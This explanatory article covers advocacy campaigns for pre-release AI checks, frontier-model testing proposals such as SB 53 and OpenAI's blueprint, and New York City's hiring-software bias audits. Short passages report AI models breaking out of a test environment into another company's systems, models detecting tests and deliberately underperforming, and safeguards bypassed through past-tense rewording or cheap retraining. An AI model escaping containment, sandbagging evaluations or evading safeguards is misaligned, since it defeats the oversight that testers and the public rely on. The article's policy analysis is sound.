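# Campaigns by AI ethics and safety organisations for checks before release and for safety standards

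## What assurance before release means and who campaigns for it

Campaigns for assurance before release are efforts by advocacy organisations to make AI developers show that a system is safe, or fair, before they put it into use. The campaigners want someone other than the developer to check the evidence, and most want an outsider to write the requirements too. The campaigns began with systems that make or inform decisions about people, such as face recognition and hiring software. Since 2023 much of the effort has gone into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which several US state laws define as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

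An unusually mixed group of organisations now supports the demand. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter in which twenty organisations asked the US Senate for binding safety standards set by the government and for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

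### The vocabulary, with a car seat as the example

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. In the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), it means measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a product, a process or an organisation. Assurance before release therefore means evidence, gathered before a system is sold or used, that the system meets stated safety or fairness requirements. Someone able to judge that evidence must check it.

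An evaluation tests what a product does. The maker of a child's car seat, for example, straps a dummy into it, runs it into a barrier and measures how far the head travels. Judging the result requires a technical standard, a document usually written by a committee, which sets how fast the crash should be and how far the head may move. An audit is an outside examination that ends in a report. An inspector might check the maker's records to see whether it really ran the crashes it describes, on seats like the ones in the shops. Certification is a written statement by a recognised body that the seat meets the standard, typically shown by a mark on the label. Under licensing, no shop may sell the seat until an authority has approved it. A country can have certification without licensing, in which case uncertified seats are still legal and parents have to look for the mark.

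Firms that test or certify can themselves be checked through accreditation, which the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes as an assessment of whether they can do this work competently and impartially.

In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen (2025) warned that people in AI policy often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, so people who agree on the word expect different things from it. Bogen suggests asking how specific an inquiry is and how independent the people doing it are. The two vary separately, since an in-house team can run a very precise test and a wholly independent group can look for harms without a fixed list. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, distinguishes producing facts from weighing them. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help with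 a dangerous task produces a fact. A reviewer who judges whether the conclusions in a company's risk report follow is weighing facts, and may never use the model. Both jobs are called auditing, and Shlegeris doubts that one organisation needs to do both.

Car seat testers know roughly what a crash is, but AI testers have no equally clear idea of what to test for. The UK roadmap acknowledges that technical standards for AI are still developing, which leaves it unclear what either the systems or their assessors should have to meet. There are plenty of AI evaluations but much less assurance. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on a bill in Congress, points out that testers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but cannot yet say when they have tested it enough to call it safe.

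### Four demands, from weakest to strongest

The mildest demand is that developers publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, in a document that US state laws call a frontier AI framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires this of developers that have a model above the computing threshold and more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to a guide by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. These developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments no later than the release of each new model, and they face fines of up to $1 million for breaking their own framework. The main complaint in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) is that such a law makes developers disclose their methods and follow them, but doesn't require the methods to be good. A developer could lawfully announce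 that it does next to nothing about these risks, and it could drop any commitment by posting a new version of its framework.

An audit of compliance goes one step further. Illinois's SB 315 is close to the California law, but from January 2028 it will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework. METR points out that the statute does not require the auditor to judge whether the models themselves are safe. The audit is better described as a check on the company's honesty than as a check before release, since it is annual and a model could be on the market for months before an auditor looks at how the company assessed it.

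Outside testers examine the product itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The code requires developers to engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. According to METR's guide, the recommended time for testing before release is at least twenty business days. The developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report justifying the remaining risk before the model goes on the European market. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal testing body, and developers choose whether to use it. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way, objects that a company can leave a voluntary arrangement at any time and that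 CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing.

Approval is the strongest of the four demands. Third Way wants mandatory vetting, with models that fail kept off the market. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, recalls that OpenAI itself once argued for licensing. CSIS, however, sees consensus emerging around published safety frameworks, the weakest of the four demands. Approval also depends heavily on the approver. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed one blueprint for required assessments and concluded that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with every frontier release.

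Some proposals fall between testing and approval. A release prohibition forbids developers to release a model whose risk is too high, but doesn't require official approval first. New York's legislature passed a rule of this kind in the 2025 version of its RAISE Act. In its 2026 federal blueprint, ARI instead proposes that private verifiers work under government supervision and that the government be able to go to court to stop a system if the other safeguards fail. Under licensing, a developer has to wait for an authority's approval, whereas under these alternatives the model is released unless someone learns of the danger early enough to stop it.

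Who sets the standard matters as much as the step on the ladder. An auditor can hold a company to its own promises or to a public body's rules. The signatories of the September 2026 letter ask first that the government, not the AI companies, set the standards.

### Why release is the line, and why it may be too late

A developer that finds a fault before release can still fix it in private. After release, the public bears the risk and the remedies are worse. A developer that lets people download a model cannot recall the copies the way a car-seat maker can recall seats. One that keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw it but cannot undo what users have already done. People judged by a system may never learn that it was involved, in which case they cannot complain. Release is also when a company most wants permission to sell, and Bogen lists control of market access among the actions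 that a test against a defined standard can lead to.

The comparison with car seats no longer holds here, because a frontier model can do harm before it is released, while a car seat in the maker's warehouse can't. Long before customers see the model, the company can be using it to write code and run experiments with access to real networks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into another company's systems (Fortune, 2026). One was an unreleased research system, which a check at release would have missed.

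The September letter cites such incidents in asking for models to be examined before both internal and external deployment. ARI's blueprint goes further and would let courts halt development and internal use as well as sale. Existing law places few checks on internal use. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use, by default every three months. An earlier draft of the law would have made such assessments public, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded an amendment that removed them from the disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential.

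### Three founding texts

Campaigners were demanding checks before release before the chatbots appeared. On 23 October 2018, at a conference of data protection regulators in Brussels, the civil society coalition The Public Voice issued twelve principles, the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Under one of them, an AI system "should be deployed only after an adequate evaluation" of its purpose, benefits and risks. The Public Voice explained in a memorandum that a project should not move forward if the assessment reveals substantial risks. The American state laws on frontier models mostly lack such a stopping rule. But the text names no outside judge and doesn't define "adequate". Rotenberg (2018), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), put the guidelines to the US government the same year.

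*Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* (Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020) proposed a federal office for face recognition modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States. The paper argued that no face recognition program works well on every face, in every light and with every camera, so a general promise of accuracy means little. No medicine is safe for everyone either, so the FDA approves each drug for stated uses. Manufacturers of face recognition software would likewise specify an intended use, and the office would sort each use by risk. Software for identifying criminal suspects would face far more scrutiny than a phone app for improving portraits. The office would be independent of the industry and expert enough to evaluate safety and efficacy for each stated use, and fees from companies might pay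 for part of its work.

Two other parts of the scheme have no close equivalent in most later proposals for frontier models. High-risk software would need a second review for each new place it is used, much as a doctor decides whether an approved drug suits a particular patient. Manufacturers and users would also have to keep statistics on errors and harms for medium- and high-risk uses. Learned-Miller and colleagues thought the approach might work for AI more generally but left that question for later.

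The third text, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dealt directly with general-purpose models. It became famous for asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. Developers and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent outside experts would audit and oversee, and governments were to use it to build new regulators and "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem". The pause did not happen, but much of the passage on audits reappears in the bills and blueprints of 2025 and 2026.

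### Who is asking, and for what

The ethics groups are concerned mainly with discrimination, rights, labour and consumer harm from systems already in use. The Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote the 2020 proposal, asks for controls matched to each use of face recognition, including bans on some uses. EPIC has campaigned for evaluation before deployment since 2018. *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (Whittaker, 2020) describes the AI Now Institute, which started at New York University, as the first university institute devoted to the social implications of AI. The institute wants companies to bear the burden of showing that their products do no harm. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, has worked on impact assessments, in which an organisation sets out a system's likely effects on people before using it. The Ada Lovelace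 Institute in London has urged governments to learn from medicines regulation and require approval before general-purpose models reach the market. The Center for Democracy and Technology is warier of relying on any single check before release, and Bogen's report for it calls for many kinds of assessment, with funding and access for independent ones.

Catastrophic-risk groups worry about misuse that could cause mass casualties and about people losing control of advanced AI. Encode, which began as a youth organisation called Encode Justice, and the Secure AI Project were two of the three sponsors of California's SB 53. Encode's record shows how much a demand can weaken before it becomes law. In October 2023 it joined the Future of Life Institute in an open letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, and two years later it was sponsoring a publication requirement. ARI, whose president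 is Brad Carson, concentrates on Congress and often compares AI developers with carmakers, banks and drug companies, which all work under federal rules. For the Center for AI Safety, testing is one interest among several. Its 2025 recommendations to the government emphasised keeping advanced chips out of the wrong hands, though its Action Fund signed the September 2026 letter.

ControlAI differs somewhat from the other campaigners because it wants legislation that prohibits the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, rather than a test such a system might pass. It briefs lawmakers one at a time, and it counted more than 110 British supporters in its report on 2025. The Future of Life Institute combines a ban with an assurance requirement for lifting it. Its 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus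 that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it.

Child-safety and consumer organisations came to frontier models later, often from campaigns about social media. Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge signed the September letter. Design It For Us, a youth-led group, asks for more than the letter does. Its petition *Tell Congress* calls for auditors embedded in the companies, outside evaluators, and regulators with the authority to block dangerous models.

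Conservative groups have made some of the boldest requests. In May 2026 Humans First organised a letter to President Trump from more than 60 of his allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, first reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment, citing nuclear materials and aircraft certification as comparisons. Staff of the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute also signed. They were asking for licensing, which went further than the September coalition's request to the Senate four months later. Axios reported that even administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval of models.

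## The case for required checks before release, and the objections

The usual argument for requiring a check before release is that developers know more about their models than anyone else does, they gain by releasing early, some of the harms are irreversible, and the courts act too late to prevent them. Campaigners who fear engineered diseases and those who fear unfair hiring software both rely on this argument, although its premises don't apply equally well to both fears.

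### The four premises

There is good evidence that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a research review for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It points out that developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. Outsiders can't easily check by building a similar model, because a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

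A company that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Many of the harms from early release fall on people who are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders, such as the victims of fake sexual images. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to hurry through tests to meet a launch date. Companies sometimes have reason not to rush, since a bad launch can lose them customers too, but this protects customers better than it protects other people.

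The standard example of irreversible harm is a medicine. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, mainly for children with strep throat, after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the bottles, but more than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the last of them. Inspectors could not retrieve copies of an AI model that people had already downloaded. Many AI harms can be reversed, however. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the developer can correct it and the customer can claim the money back.

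The argument against relying on the courts is partly practical. According to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the largest technology firms can often treat fines as a routine expense, and investigations tend to start only after a journalist, researcher or whistleblower has exposed the harm. Bengio and colleagues add that claimants may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice when a developer, an application builder, a business and a user all contributed to it. Damages also cannot undo a mass poisoning, and they may exceed everything the company owns. The threat of a lawsuit still deters carelessness where victims know whom to sue and the company can pay. The argument is therefore strongest for catastrophes and for decisions that people never learn a machine had influenced.

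The most serious objection to required checks is that there are no tests yet that can find the danger in AI systems. Without such tests, a required check could be useless even if all four premises are true.

### Medicines and aircraft

Campaigners often answer that medicines and aircraft once posed the same problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes how the FDA handles a new drug. The company first tests the drug on animals, then needs the agency's permission to run trials on people. The first phase establishes a safe dose in fewer than 100 participants. The next tests the drug's effectiveness in several hundred patients, and the last involves up to 3,000 volunteers and can run for four years. The company and the agency agree beforehand on an endpoint, the measurement that will decide whether the drug has worked. FDA experts then spend six to ten months reviewing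 the results.

Aircraft go through what the Federal Aviation Administration calls type certification. The manufacturer and the agency work out a set of ground and flight tests that together would show that the design meets the safety rules. Once the agency has verified the results, the manufacturer may produce and sell aircraft of that design.

Parts of the FDA's approval model carry over well to AI. The company has to prove its product is safe, so the public doesn't have to wait for injuries and then prove it is unsafe. AI Now Institute found that the FDA's ability to act drops sharply once a drug is on the market. An approval rule also produces knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, who advised AI Now Institute on its study, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI developers now sell models whose workings they cannot fully explain,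 and nobody requires them to find out how the models work.

The comparison with drug approval is weaker on what the tests should measure. A trial can show whether a drug shrinks a certain tumour, but nobody can say whether a general-purpose model is safe without knowing what people will do with it, and its maker may not know. Developers also keep updating their models, whereas a drug is a fixed substance. Doctors and insurers can refuse a drug that the FDA was wrong to approve, but few professionals screen chatbots on behalf of users. The people most affected by an AI system are often not its users, as when an employer uses hiring software to assess applicants.

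AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute drew different conclusions from the same agency. AI Now Institute thinks drug-style approval suits finished applications but may be unworkable for the underlying model. For models, it suggests looking at how financial regulation handles risks to a whole system. It takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants one approval for the model itself, because a fault there spreads to every product built on it, and a second for high-risk applications. The better approach seems to depend on the danger. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, that ability is present wherever the model is used, and a laboratory can test for it before anyone has designed a product. Unfair rejection of job applicants also depends on the employer's data and settings, which a test of the model alone would miss.

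Third Way's August 2026 memo cites cars, medicines and nuclear energy as precedents for mandatory vetting. Cars are an odd choice, since American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards rather than wait for approval. The memo is franker than most about the faults of the drug regulator, the FDA, which it says can take years or even decades to act. It gives the example of a sunscreen ingredient approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia.

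Aviation may be the closer match, and *Certified Safe* bases its scheme mainly on it. There are few frontier models, as there are few new airliners, so officials could design tests for each one. Under the scheme, a developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for that model, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The list would be hard to write because nobody understands how frontier models fail as well as engineers understand how wings fail.

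### The parts of a release requirement

A law that only orders developers to test before release leaves most of the important choices open. A June 2026 proposal from OpenAI, a company it would regulate, shows how much those choices matter. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), the blueprint mentioned earlier, sets out a federal framework that would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. Khan (2026) annotated it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, under the same title.

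The blueprint covers "the most capable frontier models" but does not define which models qualify. Laws usually set the threshold by the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to count but an imperfect guide to danger. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not account for. Rules must also define when an updated model counts as a new one. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for re-evaluation, so that small updates can be released without a new review, but leaves setting them for later.

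The document covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. It does not cover discrimination, fraud or invasions of privacy, and Khan considers this narrowing the most consequential choice in the document. The narrower scope favours the catastrophic-risk groups over the ethics groups. Khan observes that loss of control and self-improvement are the only two dangers on the list with no accepted way to measure them, though a short list should otherwise be easier to administer. Several provisions depend on the term "severe risk", which the document does not define.

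OpenAI wants civilian scientists to do the testing. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that a White House executive order that same week had put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks. Third Way thinks private testing firms would offer some protection from political interference, but warns that firms paid by the developers they check could become rubber stamps and would have more trouble getting classified information. OpenAI wants private assessors for its periodic reviews. Khan questions this because outside assessors make sense when officials have too much work, and there are only about five frontier developers.

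The testers also need access. Bengio and colleagues report that testers with limited access or resources often miss faults. The blueprint would give CAISI secure computers and help from the security agencies, but it does not list what a developer must hand over before a release. A developer could provide only an ordinary user account, or it could provide a version of the model without its safeguards and the company's own test results. The FDA, by comparison, can inspect a company's records and, in some cases, its internal emails.

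The blueprint also sets no pass mark. CAISI would assess the model and its safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not "approve or block deployments". A developer that disagreed could still release the model, provided it published the findings and its response. Khan likens the arrangement to a well-funded government red team combined with a disclosure rule. She grants that there is a respectable reason not to let a single official censor stand between a company and the public. But for the worst dangers, neither publicity nor a later lawsuit would stop a release that the testers had warned against. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for aviation-style rules under which the government could block a release.

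Officials may be able to block a model even if the statute doesn't give them that power. In June 2026 the government used an export control order to suspend access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 after another company had found a way around its safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Third Way sees the episode as evidence that the government already has a veto, but without criteria for using it. It would prefer a veto set out in law, with blocks that expire and that officials can reverse.

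Under OpenAI's proposal, developers could also release "without penalty" if CAISI missed its deadline, whatever the reason for the delay. Developers would then benefit from slow testing, and Congress could disable the whole requirement by underfunding the agency. But if developers had to wait indefinitely, officials would have no reason to hurry. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Drug law offers a loose precedent. The 1938 act gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress raised this to 180 in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

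The requirement also has no start date. It would apply once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", and the blueprint does not say who would decide when it did.

### What tests can rule out

The most serious objection is that the science of evaluation is too immature to support a legal requirement. Bengio and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this. Many standard tests do not measure the ability they are meant to, and good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one experiment, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and in experiments some have deliberately underperformed. Developers cannot give a robust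 estimate of the chance that a model will behave in a particular harmful way, although makers of other safety-critical products must often provide such estimates.

Even perfect tests can miss rare failures that add up when a model is widely used. Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials of a model and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000. The testers can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 1 in 1,000. If people then use the model ten million times in similar ways, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 10,000 failures. The true number could also be zero, because the test result only sets an upper limit on the failure rate.

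The same arithmetic applies to a drug trial with 3,000 volunteers. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of not appearing in the trial, which is one reason the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval. Testing a model three million times is far easier than recruiting three million volunteers, and if no test failed, the limit on the failure rate would fall to one in a million.

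More trials do not help, however, if the assumptions are wrong. The calculation assumes that the testers drew their cases at random from the uses the model will meet, that the trials are statistically independent, that the testers recognise every failure, and that the model behaves the same way after release. The first assumption fails when a malicious user tries one wording after another until something works. Researchers have bypassed safeguards just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. The last assumption fails if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. In either case, the real failure rate could be far above 1 in 1,000 even if the model passed every test.

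Campaigners can reply that a test may find a danger even if it cannot prove safety. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Campaigners can also argue, with Kapczynski, that the science will mature faster once companies need it in order to sell. The history of drug regulation only partly supports this. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, well before clinical trials took their modern form. But chemists could already detect the poison in the elixir, and did so as soon as a laboratory tested it for toxicity. There is no comparable test for loss of control. The objection is therefore stronger against certificates of safety than against a duty to test, with a power to stop the release if the tests find a danger. Third Way, which favours vetting, concedes that calling a model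 safe is an assessment and not a scientific fact.

### Setting, cost and delay

Another objection is that harm depends on where and how people use a model, which a check at release cannot foresee. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* notes that, for as little as $200, someone can retrain a model to remove its safeguards after it has passed the check. One reply is the Ada Lovelace Institute's second approval for risky applications, together with monitoring after release. The AI Now Institute adds that developers should at least document the underlying model and its training data, so that whoever tests the application can use that information. The Centre for Future Generations goes further and wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop at all. It regards testing before release as necessary but insufficient, partly because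 thieves could steal a dangerous model that its developer had decided not to release.

Cost is a worry mainly for small firms. A multi-stage drug trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that such costs tend to leave a market to large companies. It suggests lighter requirements for small developers with few users, and help with compliance. A high threshold would give small firms much of the same relief, since a firm that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can presumably afford a review. Khan still objects, comparing the requirement to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the top tier. She says nobody can tell how much it will hurt until the law states the threshold and who pays. Exempting firms by size also has a drawback, because a small company can build a dangerous model.

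Critics also argue that established companies would gain, and some of these companies have asked for licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in 2023, and Microsoft lobbied for a licensing scheme. Licensing can keep rivals out, and a large firm can also influence the regulator. By one estimate from 2022, company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and the agency negotiates with the industry over how to spend them. Over a five-year period, about a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest. The problem is worse in AI because most of the experts work for the developers.

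These objections have partial remedies. AI Now Institute objects to the FDA's industry fees largely because the agency has to bargain with companies and account to them for the money. A levy fixed by law would avoid that, so Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendation of compulsory industry fees conflicts with AI Now Institute's position less than it appears to. To address the expertise problem, Khan would let companies contribute to the testing methods while a public body publishes them, has outsiders validate them and keeps the final say. None of these remedies removes large companies' advantage, so supporters of a requirement have to argue that the dangers justify it.

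Requiring approval before release also delays a model's benefits to people such as doctors and programmers. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics of licensing whom AI Now Institute quotes, predict "technological stagnation". AI Now Institute answers that regulators should weigh benefits against risks, as the FDA does, and that developers should have to produce evidence of the benefits. This is reasonable for a medical application but hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has many different uses and benefits.

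The harm from delay depends on its length and on how many models have to wait. Delaying a handful of models by a few weeks is reasonable if the tests have a fair chance of finding something serious, but a delay close to the four years of a late-stage drug trial would outlast several generations of models. Even a short delay can be harmful when the model would help people defend themselves, for instance by finding flaws in their software before criminals do. Third Way proposes releasing such models in stages, giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first.

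## Checks on systems that make decisions about people

The choice between checking a model and checking the finished application matters most to the ethics groups, because the harms they worry about depend on how an organisation uses its software. They want someone to examine a program that scores, ranks or sorts people before an employer, lender, landlord, hospital or police force relies on it. Some of their bills call for a bias audit, in which an outsider compares how often the software favours men and women, or people of different races. Others call for an impact assessment, which the organisation that built or uses the software can often write itself.

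The groups can cite many cases of bias. McCormack and Schwarz, in *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired*, an article for the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), describe a résumé scanner that marked down applications mentioning women's sports. Another system rated being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school as the best predictors of success in a job. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a briefing for legislators on AI auditing, cites a 2016 report by the news organisation ProPublica. The report found that COMPAS, a program for predicting who will reoffend, rated Black offenders as higher risks than white ones, even after allowing for age, sex, earlier crimes and actual reoffending.

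### How New York City's Local Law 144 works

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023, after two delays.

An employer first decides whether its software falls under the law. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the software is covered if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit, because they give its score different weight.

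An employer covered by the law must have the tool audited by someone who had no part in making, selling or using it and who has no job with, or financial stake in, the employer or the vendor. The auditor normally works from records of real applicants. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on other employers' records, and if there are too few real cases, the auditor may use test data instead. The audit therefore comes before the employer first uses the tool, but usually after it has been used on applicants elsewhere.

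The main calculation is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the software screens 200 women and 100 men for a job, and selects 60 of the women and 50 of the men for interview. The women's selection rate is 60/200, or 0.30, and the men's is 50/100, or 0.50. The impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, which means a woman's chance of an interview was three-fifths of a man's, even though more women than men got one. The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial and ethnic group and for each combination of race and sex, and may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

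Many tools give applicants a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample, and compares the shares. This is a poor guide for an employer that interviews only the top tenth, because a group can score above the median as often as other groups and still be nearly absent from the top tenth.

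Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days in advance and explain how to request another selection process, though it does not have to offer one. The employer needs a new audit every year.

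Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so the employer in the example could keep using the software provided it published the women's ratio of 0.6. American regulators of employment discrimination treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The software would have had to pass 80 of the women to reach that ratio. The city's rule includes a worked example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", on which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33.

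### Objections from both sides

Twelve civil-rights groups opposed the bill from early on, with the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.) in the lead. They wanted real consequences for companies that sell or use biased software, and warned of loopholes that would let employers avoid liability (S.T.O.P., *12 Civil Rights Groups Warn NYC Legislation May ‘Rubber-stamp’ Biased A.I*, 2020). A week before the law took effect, S.T.O.P. (2023) dismissed the audits as "civil rights theater" and said the city should have imposed a full moratorium on the technology.

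The NYCLU accepts audits in principle but finds these too narrow. McCormack and Schwarz point out that the audits leave out age, disability and pregnancy, and do not test whether a tool can measure what its vendor advertises, such as "grit". They want audits before and during use, and they want the law to bar tools that disadvantage protected groups. Axios' *NYC law promises to regulate AI in hiring, but leaves crucial gaps* (2023) reported that, without such a bar, a candidate who suspects discrimination must rely on older state and federal laws.

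A legal minimum for the ratio would be hard to apply to small groups. The city's "culture fit" example includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If one more had done so, their ratio would have risen from 0.33 to 0.44. The law would therefore need to set a minimum number of applicants, which small employers might never reach.

Employers complained about delay. In comments collected on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, the hospital group NYU Langone Health said it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, and that waiting ten business days before using its software would prolong staff shortages. Another commenter argued that the people who skim CVs for ten seconds are biased too, and nobody audits them. This is a fair point against the law as a guide for applicants, because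 a candidate who learns that a tool has a ratio of 0.7 has no comparable figure for the human recruiter who might replace it.

### What employers published

Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports tested compliance with the law a few months after it took effect. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

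The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest should have. The sample also consisted largely of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

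Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8, but employers with good results have more reason to publish them. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Publishing a low ratio could help a rejected applicant's lawyer, whereas the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year. One employer had taken down a report that included ratios below 0.8 and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

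In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined a larger collection, all 116 bias audits they could find up to November 2024. The lead author works for the American Civil Liberties Union, the NYCLU's parent organisation. The results were less reassuring than the earlier finding, as 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a single audit can contain more than twenty ratios and needs only one low figure to count. The researchers also found that some test data bore no relation to real hiring, including applicants' scores that one auditor had filled in with a random number generator.

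Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave such people out of the ratios. McCormack and Schwarz cite one audit that covered 10 million applications and left out almost 40 million more because the applicants' race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could change a result. If a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom the tool selected, and another *x* applicants of unknown group all belong to it, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x). In the earlier example, the tool selected 60 of 200 women. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could be as low as 60/250 = 0.24 or as high as 110/250 = 0.44. With the men's rate held at 0.50, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.48 to 0.88, so the audit could not show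 whether it is above or below 0.8.

On that assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the missing numbers could really have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure would be 28%.

New York City did little to look for violations of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144. The law relies on complaints, but applicants who have seen no notice have no reason to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same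 companies and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance that the city had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, from another vendor, reports that the city received only two complaints in the period, and that operators correctly directed only three of the 12 test calls the Comptroller's staff made to report a problem. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts the bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

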